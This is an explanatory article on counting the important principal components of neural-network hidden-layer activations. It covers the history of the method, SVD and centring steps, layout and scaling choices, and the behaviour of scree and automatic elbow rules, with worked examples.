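# Counting the important components of hidden-layer activations with principal component analysis and elbow rules

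## What is being counted, and where the idea came from

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat", through a series of numerical steps. Each step is a layer, and each layer consists of units. A unit takes the numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. One common function leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the unit's activation for that input. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are right often enough. The layers between input and output are hidden layers, and the number of units in a layer is its width.

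A hidden layer of width 512 turns every input into a list of 512 activations. The list can serve as the coordinates of a point in a space of 512 dimensions, so 10,000 inputs give a cloud of 10,000 points. Written as a table, the same data form the activation matrix, with one row per input and one column per unit. (Some networks process an image position by position, or a text token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. A row then usually stands for one position or one token.)

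The cloud rarely extends equally far in all directions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on, up to as many directions as there are units. Often the first few variances are large and the rest are small. An elbow rule puts the cut-off where the variances stop falling steeply and level off, and the components before that point count as important.

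### Two units, one direction

Suppose a layer has two units. Over five inputs, the first has activations 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the second has 1.1, 1.9, 3.0, 4.1 and 4.9. On a graph with one axis per unit, the five points lie almost exactly on a diagonal line, and position along that line accounts for 99.9% of the variance. The layer therefore has one important direction, which is a roughly equal mix of the two units.

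Strictly speaking, this cloud has two directions, because the points sit slightly off the line. Ignoring the last 0.1% is a decision, since it may be noise, or a later layer may multiply that small difference by a very large weight. A cut-off rule makes the decision consistent from layer to layer but doesn't ensure that it is correct.

### Width, flat directions and intrinsic dimension

Width is easy to confuse with two other numbers, and a circle shows how the three differ. Suppose a layer has 100 units and the inputs differ only in an angle θ. Let unit *j* have the activation *p*ⱼ cos θ + *q*ⱼ sin θ, where *p* and *q* are fixed, perpendicular vectors of equal length in the 100-dimensional activation space. As θ runs from 0 to 360 degrees, the activation vector traces a circle in that space.

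- The width is 100, since every point has 100 coordinates.
- The number of flat directions is 2, since the circle lies in a plane. PCA gives two equal variances and 98 zeros.
- The intrinsic dimension is 1, since a single number, the angle, fixes the position of a point on the circle.

PCA measures the second of these, which can differ greatly from the third. If each of the 100 units in the example were instead active only in its own narrow range of angles, one number would still identify every point, so the intrinsic dimension would still be 1. But the closed curve would extend into nearly all of the 100 available dimensions, with the variance spread about evenly among them, and no elbow would appear until almost the end of the list. PCA can therefore give a high count even when the underlying variation is very simple.

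Kruschke (1989), in *Distributed bottlenecks for improved generalization in back-propagation networks*, worked out how both kinds of dimension arise from the weights. The weights between two layers form a matrix, and its rank *R* is the number of linearly independent rows. A matrix of rank *R* is equivalent to a pair of smaller matrices with a virtual layer of *R* units between them, so *R* numbers carry everything that passes from one layer to the next. The weighted sums in the second layer therefore occupy at most *R* flat directions, however many units it has. Each unit then applies a nonlinear function to its sum, which places the activations on a surface of at most *R* dimensions. Kruschke noted that this surface is generally curved, and a curved surface can spread over more than *R* flat directions. Kruschke called a wide layer with a small *R* a distributed bottleneck.

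Researchers apply the term "effective dimensionality" loosely to any estimate of how many directions a layer's activations use. They calculate it in quite different ways, so a figure means little without the rule that produced it.

### What the count is for

One use of a count is to summarize roughly what a network has done to its data, either over the course of training or from layer to layer. For example, *Complexity for deep neural networks and other characteristics of deep feature representations* (Janik and Witaszczyk, 2020) pairs a measure of how nonlinear a network's computation is with a measure of the effective dimension of its representations, and tracks both during training. Researchers can also use counts to compare layers at different depths. Layer widths are a poor guide for this because the designer chooses them before training.

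The oldest practical use is finding layers that are wider than they need to be. In *Estimating the Number of Hidden Neurons of the MLP*, Santos, Barreto and Medeiros (2010) used a simple version of the procedure as a baseline for their own method. They trained a network with one oversized hidden layer, froze the weights, ran the training data through it again and collected the hidden activations. They then counted the components needed to reach 95% of the variance and trained a new network with that many hidden units.

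| Data set | Units at the start | Components for 95% of variance | Test accuracy at the start | Test accuracy after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, two classes | 10 | 3 | 99.58% | 98.92% |
| Spine disorders | 24 | 4 | 81.67% | 86.40% |
| Breast cancer | 50 | 3 | 95.38% | 95.88% |
| Ionosphere | 28 | 8 | 86.76% | 88.78% |
| Abalone | 30 | 3 | 61.50% | 65.04% |

Accuracy holds up after drastic cuts in the number of hidden units, but the apparent gains are less trustworthy. For the spine data, singular value decomposition, a closely related calculation, also gave four units when applied to the same activations. The four-unit networks trained after that calculation scored 81.24%, five points lower than the earlier networks with the same architecture. Retraining alone can therefore change accuracy by as much as the cut appeared to.

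The count depends on which table is analysed. Santos and colleagues also applied the 95% rule to a table of the error signals that training sends back to the hidden units. This gave a count of 1 for the artificial data, but a network with one hidden unit scored only 67.33% on that problem, which no single straight boundary can solve. All the error signals come from the network's two output units, so their table can never have a rank above two, whatever the hidden layer does.

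Surplus hidden units do less harm than many researchers around 1990 assumed. In *Overfitting in Neural Nets*, Caruana, Lawrence and Giles trained networks with between 2 and 800 hidden units on seven problems, using early stopping, which halts training when performance on separate data is at its best. Networks that were too large did worse on only three of the seven problems, and the difference was small. Making a network a little too small tended to hurt performance more than making it far too large. This weakens the case for using the count to guard against overfitting (fitting accidents in the training data), but doesn't affect its descriptive uses.

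### Early work, 1989 to 1997

Researchers were applying PCA to hidden activations by 1989, when Jeffrey Elman used it to examine how a hidden layer represents its inputs. The number of components became a quantity of interest slightly later, in Andreas Weigend and David Rumelhart's 1991 paper *The effective dimension of the space of hidden units*, which tracked a hidden layer's activations and weights during training. According to Santos and colleagues, the effective ranks of the activation and weight matrices became equal as the network converged, and Weigend and Rumelhart took this as a sign that training could stop.

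They used "effective dimension" to mean the rank of the covariance matrix of the hidden activations, which is the number of components with a variance above zero. In real data hardly any variance is exactly zero, so this rank needs a tolerance below which a variance is treated as zero. That makes it a threshold rule, and neither of the later accounts of their work, from Santos's group or from Levin's (below), mentions a scree test, the original elbow rule. The psychologist Raymond Cattell published that test in 1966. It plots the variances in order and keeps the components that come before the plot levels off.

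In a 1993 follow-up experiment, Weigend found that networks learn the principal directions of a problem in sequence, starting with the first. Caruana and colleagues connect this with a similar pattern they saw in the predictions of an 800-unit network as it learned to pronounce English text. Its predictions came closest first to those of the best 10-unit network, then the best 25-unit network, then the best 50-unit network. If networks generally learn this way, a component count depends on the stage of training as well as on the task and the network's width.

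Also in 1993, Levin, Leen and Moody, in *Fast Pruning Using Principal Components*, used the components to simplify trained networks. Working layer by layer, they ran a principal component analysis on the activations entering each layer and ranked the components by variance multiplied by the squared size of the weights that carry each component forward. They included the weights because, they warned, low variance does not guarantee a small effect on the error. For example, a component with a variance of 0.01 and an outgoing weight of 20 scores 4, so it ranks above one with a variance of 1 and a weight of 1, which scores 1.

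They chose the cut-off empirically, without a scree test. They removed a component, checked the error on a validation set (data held back from training), and left the component out if the error did not rise. The method projects the weights onto the remaining directions, which lowers the layer's rank but keeps all its units. In a small demonstration, they fitted a tenth-order polynomial to 20 noisy points, and removing the last four of its eleven components cut the average test error from 0.0183 to 0.0126. A theoretical formula for the best cut-off put the number to remove at three.

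The psychologist Thomas Shultz and collaborators used the scree test in two papers, but not to count components of activations. Their networks grew by adding hidden units one at a time, each on its own layer, with direct connections that skipped the layers between. Hidden activations alone would have left out the signals sent through those direct connections, so in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks* (1993) Shultz and Elman analysed contributions, an idea they took from Dennis Sanger. A contribution is the activation of a sending unit multiplied by the weight connecting it to an output unit and by the sign of the correct answer, so a positive value moves the output in the correct direction.

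They standardised the contributions to equal variance, kept the components with a variance of at least 1.0 (the variance of one standardised contribution), and then used the scree test to drop any that still explained little. Networks that compared the sum of two numbers with a third number had two components, one separating "greater" from "less" and the other "equal" from "unequal". Networks that compared the product instead of the sum had three or four.

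A year later Shultz, Oshima-Takane and Takane, in *Analysis of Unstandardized Contributions in Cross Connected Networks*, stopped standardising the contributions, dropped the sign of the correct answer, and relied on the scree test alone. One task was to tell which pair of diagonally opposite quarters of a square contained a given point. The 1993 analysis had produced two components for this task, neither with a clear role. The new one produced three, one for the correct answer and one for each of the two input coordinates, which together explained 96.0% of the variance. The networks had five or six hidden units. Some of the change came from dropping the sign, since an intermediate analysis that did so but kept the contributions standardised also gave three components. The number of important components therefore depended on how the researchers prepared the data before applying any elbow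 rule.

Their hardest task was to tell apart two interlocking spirals, for which the networks recruited 12 to 16 hidden units. In the network they describe, six components held 97.9% of the variance. The largest, with 40.7%, followed one of the input coordinates and did not show which spiral a point belonged to. That distinction lay mostly in the second and fourth components, with 20.7% and 9.8%, but even those two together put 11 of the 97 points of each spiral on the wrong side. The network classified every training point correctly, so smaller or less obvious components must have supplied the rest.

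David Opitz (1997), in *Analyzing the structure of a neural network using principal component analysis*, argued that a network's effective number of parameters often differs dramatically from its number of weights, the usual measure of its size, because weights interact. For example, two units whose activations always rise and fall together have two sets of weights but can do little more than one unit. Opitz used PCA to detect this redundancy and built the result into a penalty term, a quantity added to the error during training to favour simpler networks. This gave much more accurate estimates of network complexity than standard penalties. A companion paper from the same year, *The Effective Size of a Neural Network*, also used a principal component approach. The abstract of the penalty paper gives no cut-off rule. A penalty does not strictly need one, because it can rise smoothly as the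 variance spreads over more components, without anyone deciding which ones are important.

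## From activations to a list of variances

Every rule for counting components starts from a list of variances. Getting from a trained network to that list takes five steps.

1. Choose *N* inputs and freeze the network's weights.
2. Run the inputs through the network and record the layer's activations in a matrix with *N* rows and *d* columns, where *d* is the width.
3. Subtract each column's mean from that column. This is centring, and the result is the matrix X.
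4. Take the singular value decomposition (SVD) of X, which rewrites it as a product of three matrices, X = USVᵀ.
5. Convert each singular value *s* to an eigenvalue, *s*²/(*N* − 1).

The eigenvalues, sorted from largest to smallest, are the variances along the principal components. Together they make up the spectrum.

*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) defines a unit's representation as its responses to a finite set of inputs, such as the training or validation data, because no one can record its output for every possible input. The spectrum therefore depends on both the network and the data set. If every input is a photograph of a cat, a direction that separates cats from lorries will have almost no variance, even if the network relies on it heavily for other inputs.

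### What U, S and V hold

In the earlier two-unit layer, both units have a mean of 3, so centring turns their columns into −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and −1.9, −1.1, 0, 1.1, 1.9.

- V has one column per component, with one weight per unit. The first column is (0.71, 0.70), the near-equal mix of the two units. The second is perpendicular to it.
- S has the singular values on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Here they are 4.43 and 0.14.
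- U has one row per input and one column per component. Its first column is −0.62, −0.34, 0, 0.34, 0.62, which gives the relative positions of the five inputs along the first component.

Multiplying a column of U by its singular value gives the inputs' scores, their actual coordinates along that component. For the first component these are −2.76, −1.48, 0, 1.48 and 2.76. The squares in any column of U add up to 1, so the squared scores add up to *s*², here 19.6. Dividing by *N* − 1 = 4 gives a variance of 4.9, against 0.005 for the second component. (Some programs divide by *N* instead. That shrinks all the eigenvalues by the same factor and leaves their shares alone.)

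Scores on different components are uncorrelated, a property that Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, make part of the method's definition.

The component variances can also be computed from the covariance matrix, XᵀX/(*N* − 1), which has the units' variances on its diagonal and their covariances elsewhere. Substituting USVᵀ for X gives XᵀX = VS²Vᵀ, so the columns of V are the covariance matrix's eigenvectors, and its eigenvalues are the same *s*²/(*N* − 1). The easier method depends on the shape of the table. Kim and You (2023) note in *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data* that a covariance matrix for 50,000 columns fills 18.6 GB of memory, which the SVD avoids. With millions of rows and only 64 columns, the covariance method is easier, because a program can add up the 64 × 64 matrix batch by batch without storing X.

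The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the units' variances, so dividing an eigenvalue by this total gives its component's share of the variance. Garg, Panda and Roy (2019) interpret eigenvalues this way in *A Low Effort Approach to Structured CNN Design Using PCA*.

### A ten-unit example

Now take a layer of 10 units, measured on 101 inputs, with this spectrum:

| Component | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
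|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue | 40 | 25 | 15 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Singular value | 63 | 50 | 39 | 22 | 20 | 17 | 17 | 14 | 14 | 10 |

Since *N* − 1 is 100, each singular value is ten times the square root of its eigenvalue. The eigenvalues add up to 100, so each one is also a percentage of the total variance. The first eigenvalue is 40 times the last, but the first singular value is only about six times the last, so a plot of singular values looks flatter than a plot of eigenvalues from the same layer. Anyone looking for an elbow needs to know which one is plotted.

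### What happens without centring

The centring step is easy to leave out by accident. Functions that compute a covariance matrix usually subtract the means automatically, but an SVD function decomposes the matrix as supplied. Kim and You add that textbooks and tutorials often pass over the step with a phrase like "assume the data is centered". The PCA function in the Python library scikit-learn centres the data but does not scale them. Roman (2017) showed this with equivalent code in *unclear help file for sklearn.decomposition.pca*, after another user complained that the documentation did not mention centring or scaling.

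Suppose one unit has an activation of 10 for each of three inputs, while a second has −1, 0 and 1. Only the second unit varies, so the correct variances are 1 and 0. Without centring, the singular values are 17.3 and 1.4, which the formula converts to 150 and 1. The first component then appears to account for 99.3% of the total variance, even though it points along the first unit, whose activation never changes.

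In general, if A is the uncentred matrix and *m* is the vector of column means, then

AᵀA = XᵀX + *N* *m* *m*ᵀ.

The extra term lies entirely in the direction of *m*. If the mean is large, the first component tends to point mostly in that direction. *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning* (2014) also derives this tendency. Large means are common in hidden layers. A unit with the widely used ReLU function, which replaces negative sums with zero, has a positive mean if it is ever active.

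Suppose the ten-unit layer has a mean vector of length 20, equivalent to an average activation of about 6.3 in every unit. Kim and You bound how far the first uncentred direction can deviate from the mean. For this layer, their bound guarantees a cosine of at least 0.95 between the two (1 would mean parallel), whichever way the mean points. If the mean lies along the tenth component, the uncentred spectrum is 405, 40, 25, 15, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2. The first entry is 80% of the total, and the number of components needed to reach 90% drops from six to three.

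Subtracting the means is always correct, and it is simpler than the informal fix of skipping centring and discarding the first component. That fix works fairly well in the case just described, where it loses only the direction with a variance of 1. But if the mean lies along the first component of the centred data, the uncentred list begins 444, 25, 15, and discarding the first entry also discards the direction that held 40% of the real variance.

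### Covariance or correlation

Centring only moves the cloud, whereas scaling changes its shape. Scaling usually divides each centred column by its standard deviation, so every unit has a variance of 1 and the covariance matrix becomes the correlation matrix. *Linear Dimensionality Reduction* (2022) presents centring and scaling together as standard procedure, on the grounds that they direct the analysis to inner structure such as the correlations between columns.

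Scaling can have a large effect. Two uncorrelated units with standard deviations of 10 and 1 give eigenvalues of 100 and 1 before scaling, which looks like one important direction. After scaling, both eigenvalues are 1, so the two directions look equally important.

A good reason to scale the units in a ReLU layer is that their variances depend partly on an arbitrary choice of weights. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output the same for every input, but it makes the unit's variance 100 times larger. This changes the covariance spectrum but not the correlation spectrum. However, scaling gives a unit that barely responds as much variance as the most active unit in the layer, even if its small fluctuations are mostly noise. A unit that never responds can't be scaled, because its standard deviation is zero, and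 has to be left out. Neither choice is right for every purpose, though the covariance version has the advantage of keeping the activation sizes that the next layer receives.

A different adjustment rescales rows so that every activation vector has the same length. This checks whether a few very long vectors are producing the result. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) centres but does not standardise the activations of Google's language model Gemma 3 4B in its main analysis. As a check, the paper repeats the PCA at one layer with unit-length vectors.

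Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared the options directly in *When Does Depth Help?*. They studied TabPFN-3, a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) that classifies the rows of data tables. At each of 24 layers, they counted the components needed for 90% of the variance. The count rose and then fell with depth. They repeated the measurement on six data sets after changing the scale of the activations.

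| Activations | Highest count ÷ first-layer count | Highest count ÷ last-layer count |
|---|---|---|
| Centred only | 4.00 | 2.41 |
| Rows rescaled to equal length | 3.70 | 2.35 |
| Columns standardised | 3.16 | 1.69 |

The rise and fall remain after both adjustments, so differences in scale do not cause the pattern. They do affect its size, since standardising the columns removes about half of the late fall (measured as the excess over a ratio of 1). Gong and colleagues also list ratios for whitening, a transformation that gives all components equal variance, and these are identical to the unadjusted ones. This is puzzling because, if they had fully whitened each layer before counting, the spectrum would have been flat everywhere and both ratios should have been close to 1.

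Multiplying the whole table by one number leaves every share unchanged, so the shares don't measure how tightly the points cluster. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, collected metaphors on 12 topics from 15 language models and used another network to turn each response into a vector. Within each model, the metaphors about time clustered most tightly. Yet two measures calculated from the spectrum put time among the topics whose responses varied in the most directions, because their scatter, though small, was spread across many directions.

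### Where in the layer to record

"The activations of a layer" can mean several things. Garg and colleagues recorded the weighted sums before the nonlinear function, while Janik and Witaszczyk recorded the values after ReLU. The two can have different numbers of components, as Kruschke's analysis of curved surfaces implies. Suppose two units have weighted sums of (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, −1) for three inputs. These points lie on a line, so they have one component. ReLU turns them into (0, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 0), which form a triangle, and the variances of the components become 0.50 and 0.17. The second component now has a quarter of the total variance, although the layer has received no new information.

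Batch normalisation, common in image classifiers, also changes the covariance spectrum. After training, it shifts each unit's activations and multiplies them by a constant specific to that unit. Centring removes the shift, but the multiplication has the same effect as any other rescaling of columns. Raghu and colleagues saw a mild form of this. Their similarity measure first keeps the directions that hold 99% of the variance, and by that measure batch-normalised layers were almost, but not quite, identical to the layers just before them. They attributed the small gap to a change in which directions were kept. Standardising the columns would remove the effect, since it cancels each unit's constant.

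Transformers usually normalise each token's vector separately, which can greatly change how the variance is spread across components. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the spectrum of Pythia-160M, a small language model, on 65,705 activation vectors from 88 articles. The first principal component holds 64% of the variance in the last layer's output, but only 6% after the final normalisation, which puts the tokens' vectors on a similar scale. Whether the last layer's variance looks concentrated therefore depends on whether the activations were recorded before or after that normalisation.

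In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream, so a researcher can also choose whether to record the stream or the addition. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) finds that the additions from a single layer of a Llama model typically occupy about 500 to 800 of the stream's 4,096 dimensions. The stream itself can have a quite different spectrum because it also contains the additions of earlier layers.

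### What counts as a row

In a simple network, each input supplies one row. Convolutional layers, the main component of many image classifiers, apply the same small filters at every position in an image, and each filter's outputs form a channel. With *C* channels and a grid of *H* × *W* positions, one image produces *H* × *W* × *C* numbers. There are three common ways to arrange these numbers into rows.

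Janik and Witaszczyk treat each position as a row and each channel as a column, because they regard the set of filters as the layer's basic computing unit. Garg and colleagues do the same to find redundant filters. A second option is to flatten the grid, so that each image is a row and each combination of position and channel is a column. Raghu and colleagues keep channels as columns when comparing two versions of the same layer, but flatten the grid when comparing different layers, whose positions do not correspond. A third option is to average each channel over all positions, which gives one row per image and one column per channel.

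Janik and Witaszczyk's main network, ResNet-56, shows how much the table's dimensions vary. Its early layers have 16 channels on a 32 × 32 grid and its late layers have 64 channels on an 8 × 8 grid. For 10,000 images:

| Layout | Early layer, rows × columns | Most components possible | Late layer, rows × columns | Most components possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each position a row | 10,240,000 × 16 | 16 | 640,000 × 64 | 64 |
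| Positions flattened into columns | 10,000 × 16,384 | 9,999 | 10,000 × 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Average over positions | 10,000 × 16 | 16 | 10,000 × 64 | 64 |

The early layer has the higher ceiling on the count when positions are flattened, but the late layer has the higher ceiling in the other two layouts. Changing only the layout could therefore reverse a trend in the count from early to late layers.

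The layouts also treat location differently. Suppose a single channel on an 8 × 8 grid detects a bright spot, and every image contains exactly one spot, equally often at each of the 64 positions. The activation is 1 at the spot and 0 elsewhere. If each position is a row, there is one column and therefore one component. If the positions are flattened into one row per image, the spot's location becomes part of the pattern, and there are 63 components of equal variance. If the activations are averaged over positions, every image gives 1/64, so there is no variance and there are no components. All three counts are correct. The first layout captures variety among local responses, the second captures variety among whole activation maps, and averaging keeps only differences in how strongly each channel responds overall.

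For language models, the rows usually come from either every token or only the last token of each text. Using every token gives far more rows and covers everything the layer processes. But many of those rows come from common words and punctuation, neighbouring rows come from the same passage, and a few tokens with extremely large activations can dominate the first component. A text-generating model predicts what comes next from the last token's vector, which can draw on the whole text, so this vector suits questions about how the model represents complete prompts or sentences. But each text supplies only one row, so the 88 articles behind the Pythia measurement would give 88 rows.

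### Why the count cannot exceed *N* − 1

Two points always lie on a line, three always lie in a plane, and in general *N* points span at most *N* − 1 independent directions, however many coordinates each point has. After centring, each column of X sums to zero, so the last row is minus the sum of the others and adds no new direction. Since X also has only *d* columns, it has at most min(*N* − 1, *d*) non-zero singular values.

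The 101 inputs in the ten-unit example would allow 100 components, but the layer's width limits the number to 10. With only six inputs, PCA could find at most five components in the same layer. With last-token vectors from the 88 articles, it could find at most 87 in each 768-unit layer of Pythia-160M, and a researcher who overlooked the number of inputs might mistake this limit for a property of the model.

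The limit could easily affect a result drawn from Schaeffer and colleagues' data. When they pooled 750 responses on a topic, they needed between 60 and 110 components to account for 90% of the variance. A single model supplied 50 responses per topic, and a table with 50 rows cannot have more than 49 components. A difference between the pooled count and a single model's count would therefore be partly due to table size.

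Small samples also distort the eigenvalues that remain, so a spectrum can be inaccurate even when the sample is large enough to stay clear of the limit. The Llama measurement found 500 to 800 directions, well below its limit, but it used 4,096 tokens for 4,096 dimensions, which is only one row per column. Garg and colleagues found that about 100 rows per filter were enough to detect redundancy. For a layer with 512 filters on a 2 × 2 grid, that comes to 51,200 rows from 12,800 images. For 64 filters on a 32 × 32 grid, it comes to 6,400 rows, which seven images could supply. Those rows would come from overlapping patches of the same few images, so they would vary much less than their number suggests. The number of separate images or texts is therefore worth reporting alongside the number of rows.

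## Elbow rules for choosing the cut-off

Once a researcher has the spectrum, they still have to decide where the important components end. In the scree test, from Cattell's *The Scree Test For The Number Of Factors* (1966), the analyst does this by eye. Scree is the loose rubble at the foot of a cliff. The analyst keeps the components with large eigenvalues, which form the cliff, and discards those with small eigenvalues, which form the rubble.

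Johnston (1970), in *Empirical statistical sampling distributions of some indices of the number of factors*, explains that the scree test assumes that the eigenvalues that come from error lie on a straight line, which may slope, and that the eigenvalues that matter lie off it. The ten-unit layer from the previous section, with eigenvalues 40, 25, 15, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1, fits this description well. A line through the last seven values falls by about 0.6 per component. Extended back to the third position, it reaches 5.3, but the third eigenvalue is 15. The first three eigenvalues all lie well above the line, so the scree test keeps three components.

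### How far human judges agree

Real plots are seldom this clear. Johnston simulated samples of 30, 60 and 120 people from one known population of 15 variables with five major factors, producing 300 correlation matrices. Five raters then applied the scree test to each matrix. Their reliabilities were 0.071, 0.054 and 0.054, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Johnston had planned to compare the scree test with other methods but dropped it as too unreliable.

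Those figures probably make the raters look worse than they were. Reliability is the share of the variation in the answers that comes from real differences between the plots, and all of Johnston's plots came from the same population. If every plot has a true count of five and raters answer five or six at random, no rater is wrong by more than one, yet the reliability is zero. *Inter-Rater Reliability of Scree Test and Mean Square Ratio Test* (1979) also found very low reliabilities, but it used the same design (five raters and 100 samples at each of three sizes), so it has the same weakness and may use the same data.

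*Factors Affecting Reliability of Interpretations of Scree Plots* (1998) is harder to dismiss, because its plots came from different data sets. Six experienced and 11 novice raters each read ten plots, five from artificial data and five from real data. Agreement was 0.33 for both groups on the artificial plots, and 0.05 and 0.00 on the real ones. The novices were slightly more consistent than the experienced raters. Five real plots are a small sample, but they are closer than the artificial ones to the plots a researcher gets from a hidden layer.

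Low agreement doesn't mean the scree test is always far off. Cattell and Vogelmann tried it in 1977 on 15 artificial data sets with known answers, and it did better than keeping every component with a variance of at least 1. In 1982 Zwick and Velicer drew ten samples from each of 48 known populations and found the scree test among the two best of four rules. Both experiments used data built to contain a definite number of components, so they show that people can often find a break when there is one, but they didn't test what people do when there is none.

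### Automatic rules

A formula removes the disagreement between judges. Write the eigenvalues as λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λₙ. Four simple rules are:

- **Largest drop.** Keep the first *k* components, where *k* makes λₖ − λₖ₊₁ as large as possible.
- **Largest ratio.** Keep the first *k* components, where *k* makes λₖ / λₖ₊₁ as large as possible.
- **Largest second difference.** Place the elbow at the component *i* that makes λᵢ₋₁ − 2λᵢ + λᵢ₊₁ as large as possible. This quantity is the drop just before component *i* minus the drop just after it, so it is large where a steep fall suddenly becomes a gentle one.
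- **Greatest distance from the chord.** Draw a straight line, the chord, from the first point of the plot to the last. Place the elbow at the point that lies furthest below it. At component *i* the height of the chord is λ₁ − (*i* − 1)(λ₁ − λₙ)/(*n* − 1).

Ville Satopää and colleagues based Kneedle, their 2011 algorithm for finding bends in curves, on the idea behind the chord rule. The vertical distance from the curve to the chord and the distance at right angles to the chord differ by a constant factor, so both are largest at the same point. For the same reason, stretching either axis doesn't change the chosen point, whereas the proportions of a graph can easily mislead someone judging the bend by eye.

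Here are all four quantities for the ten-unit layer:

| Component | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue | 40 | 25 | 15 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Drop to the next | **15** | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | – |
| Ratio to the next | 1.60 | 1.67 | **3.00** | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 | – |
| Second difference | – | 5 | 0 | **9** | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | – |
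| Distance below the chord | 0 | 10.7 | 16.3 | **22.0** | 18.7 | 15.3 | 11.0 | 7.7 | 3.3 | 0 |

The largest-drop rule keeps one component, and the largest-ratio rule keeps three. The second difference and the chord rule both place the elbow at the fourth point, and whether that means three components or four depends on convention. Under Cattell's reading, the fourth point is the first component to discard, so the count is three, but a program that prints the position of the elbow will print 4. Two papers can therefore find the same elbow in identical spectra and report different counts.

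The largest-drop rule is biased towards the top of the list, where the eigenvalues are biggest. Tiny eigenvalues at the bottom can produce huge ratios, which biases the largest-ratio rule the other way. If the last eigenvalue were 0.5 instead of 1, the final ratio would be 4 and the rule would keep nine components. The second difference depends on only three neighbouring values, so changing one of them can move the elbow. Raising the first eigenvalue from 40 to 45 lifts the second difference at component 2 from 5 to 10, which moves the elbow there and cuts the count from three to one.

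Raîche, Walls and colleagues (2013), in *Non-Graphical Solutions for Cattell's Scree Test*, tested the second-difference rule on simulated data with three or six major components among 36 or 72 variables. They kept only components that came before the elbow and whose eigenvalues passed a comparison with random data. The rule was right in 17% to 50% of cases, depending on the condition. Most of its errors were underestimates, and on average it kept two or three components too few.

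They also tried a rule closer to Cattell's own reasoning. For each component, it draws a line from the last eigenvalue through the one just after that component's, extends the line back to the component, and keeps the component if its eigenvalue is on or above the line. The rule was right in 20% to 82% of cases, and did best with strong components and large samples. On the ten-unit layer it would keep five components, and would keep three only with an extra condition, such as requiring each kept eigenvalue to exceed the average of 10.

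### Splitting the spectrum into two groups

*Automatic dimensionality selection from the scree plot* (Zhu and Ghodsi, 2006) uses all the eigenvalues instead of a few neighbouring ones. Its method treats the first *q* eigenvalues as a sample from one bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and the remaining *n* − *q* as a sample from another, with a different mean but the same variance. For each possible *q*, it fits the two distributions and calculates how probable the observed eigenvalues are under them. The number of important components is the *q* that gives the highest probability.

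In symbols, let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the averages of the two groups. The estimate of the shared variance is

σ² = [Σ(λᵢ − *m*₁)² + Σ(λⱼ − *m*₂)²] / (*n* − 2),

where the first sum runs over the first *q* eigenvalues and the second over the rest. The profile log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability to be maximised, is

ℓ(*q*) = −(*n*/2) log(2πσ²) − (*n* − 2)/2.

Only σ² depends on *q*, so the method chooses the split with the smallest total squared distance between eigenvalues and their group averages. The groups must share a variance because otherwise a group with a single eigenvalue would have zero variance and infinite likelihood, and the method would always choose such a split.

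For the ten-unit layer, the total squared distances for *q* = 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 518, 252, 328 and 674. The smallest is at *q* = 2, so the method keeps two components. It groups the third eigenvalue with the smaller ones because the first three, 40, 25 and 15, are too far apart to form a compact group. This is a drawback for hidden layers, where the leading eigenvalues usually differ widely.

Zhu and Ghodsi mention that analysts sometimes draw scree plots with square roots or logarithms of the eigenvalues. Square roots are equivalent to singular values, and switching to them changes two of the five answers:

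| Rule | Components kept, using eigenvalues | Components kept, using singular values |
|---|---|---|
| Largest drop | 1 | 3 |
| Largest ratio | 3 | 3 |
| Second difference, excluding the elbow | 3 | 3 |
| Distance from the chord, excluding the elbow | 3 | 3 |
| Two-group likelihood | 2 | 3 |

The ratio rule gives the same count for eigenvalues and singular values, because taking square roots doesn't change which ratio is largest. Choosing the largest drop between consecutive logarithms gives the same cut-off as the ratio rule, because the difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of their ratio.

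### What the rules return when there is no elbow

All five rules pick the best candidate in the list, so they always return a cut-off, even when the spectrum has no elbow. One example of such a spectrum is a power law, in which the *i*-th eigenvalue is *i*⁻ᵅ. With α = 1, the eigenvalues fall smoothly as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on down to 1/*n*.

The chord runs from (1, 1) to (*n*, 1/*n*), so its slope is −1/*n*. At component *i*, the curve lies below the chord by

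*g*(*i*) = 1 − (*i* − 1)/*n* − 1/*i*.

This distance is greatest where its derivative, −1/*n* + 1/*i*², is zero, which gives

*i* = √*n*.

The chord rule therefore places the elbow at component 10 when the plot has 100 components and at component 100 when it has 10,000, even though the first 100 eigenvalues are the same in both cases. A researcher who computed all 10,000 but plotted only the first 100 would also get 10.

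The singular values of the same data fall as 1/√*i*, so the same steps put their elbow at [(*n* + √*n*)/2]^(2/3). If the logarithms of the eigenvalues are plotted against the ranks themselves, the elbow is at (*n* − 1)/ln *n*.

| What the plot shows | Elbow for 100 components | Elbow for 10,000 components |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues | 10 | 100 |
| Singular values | 14 | 294 |
| Logarithms of the eigenvalues | 22 | 1,086 |
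| Logarithms on both axes | none | none |

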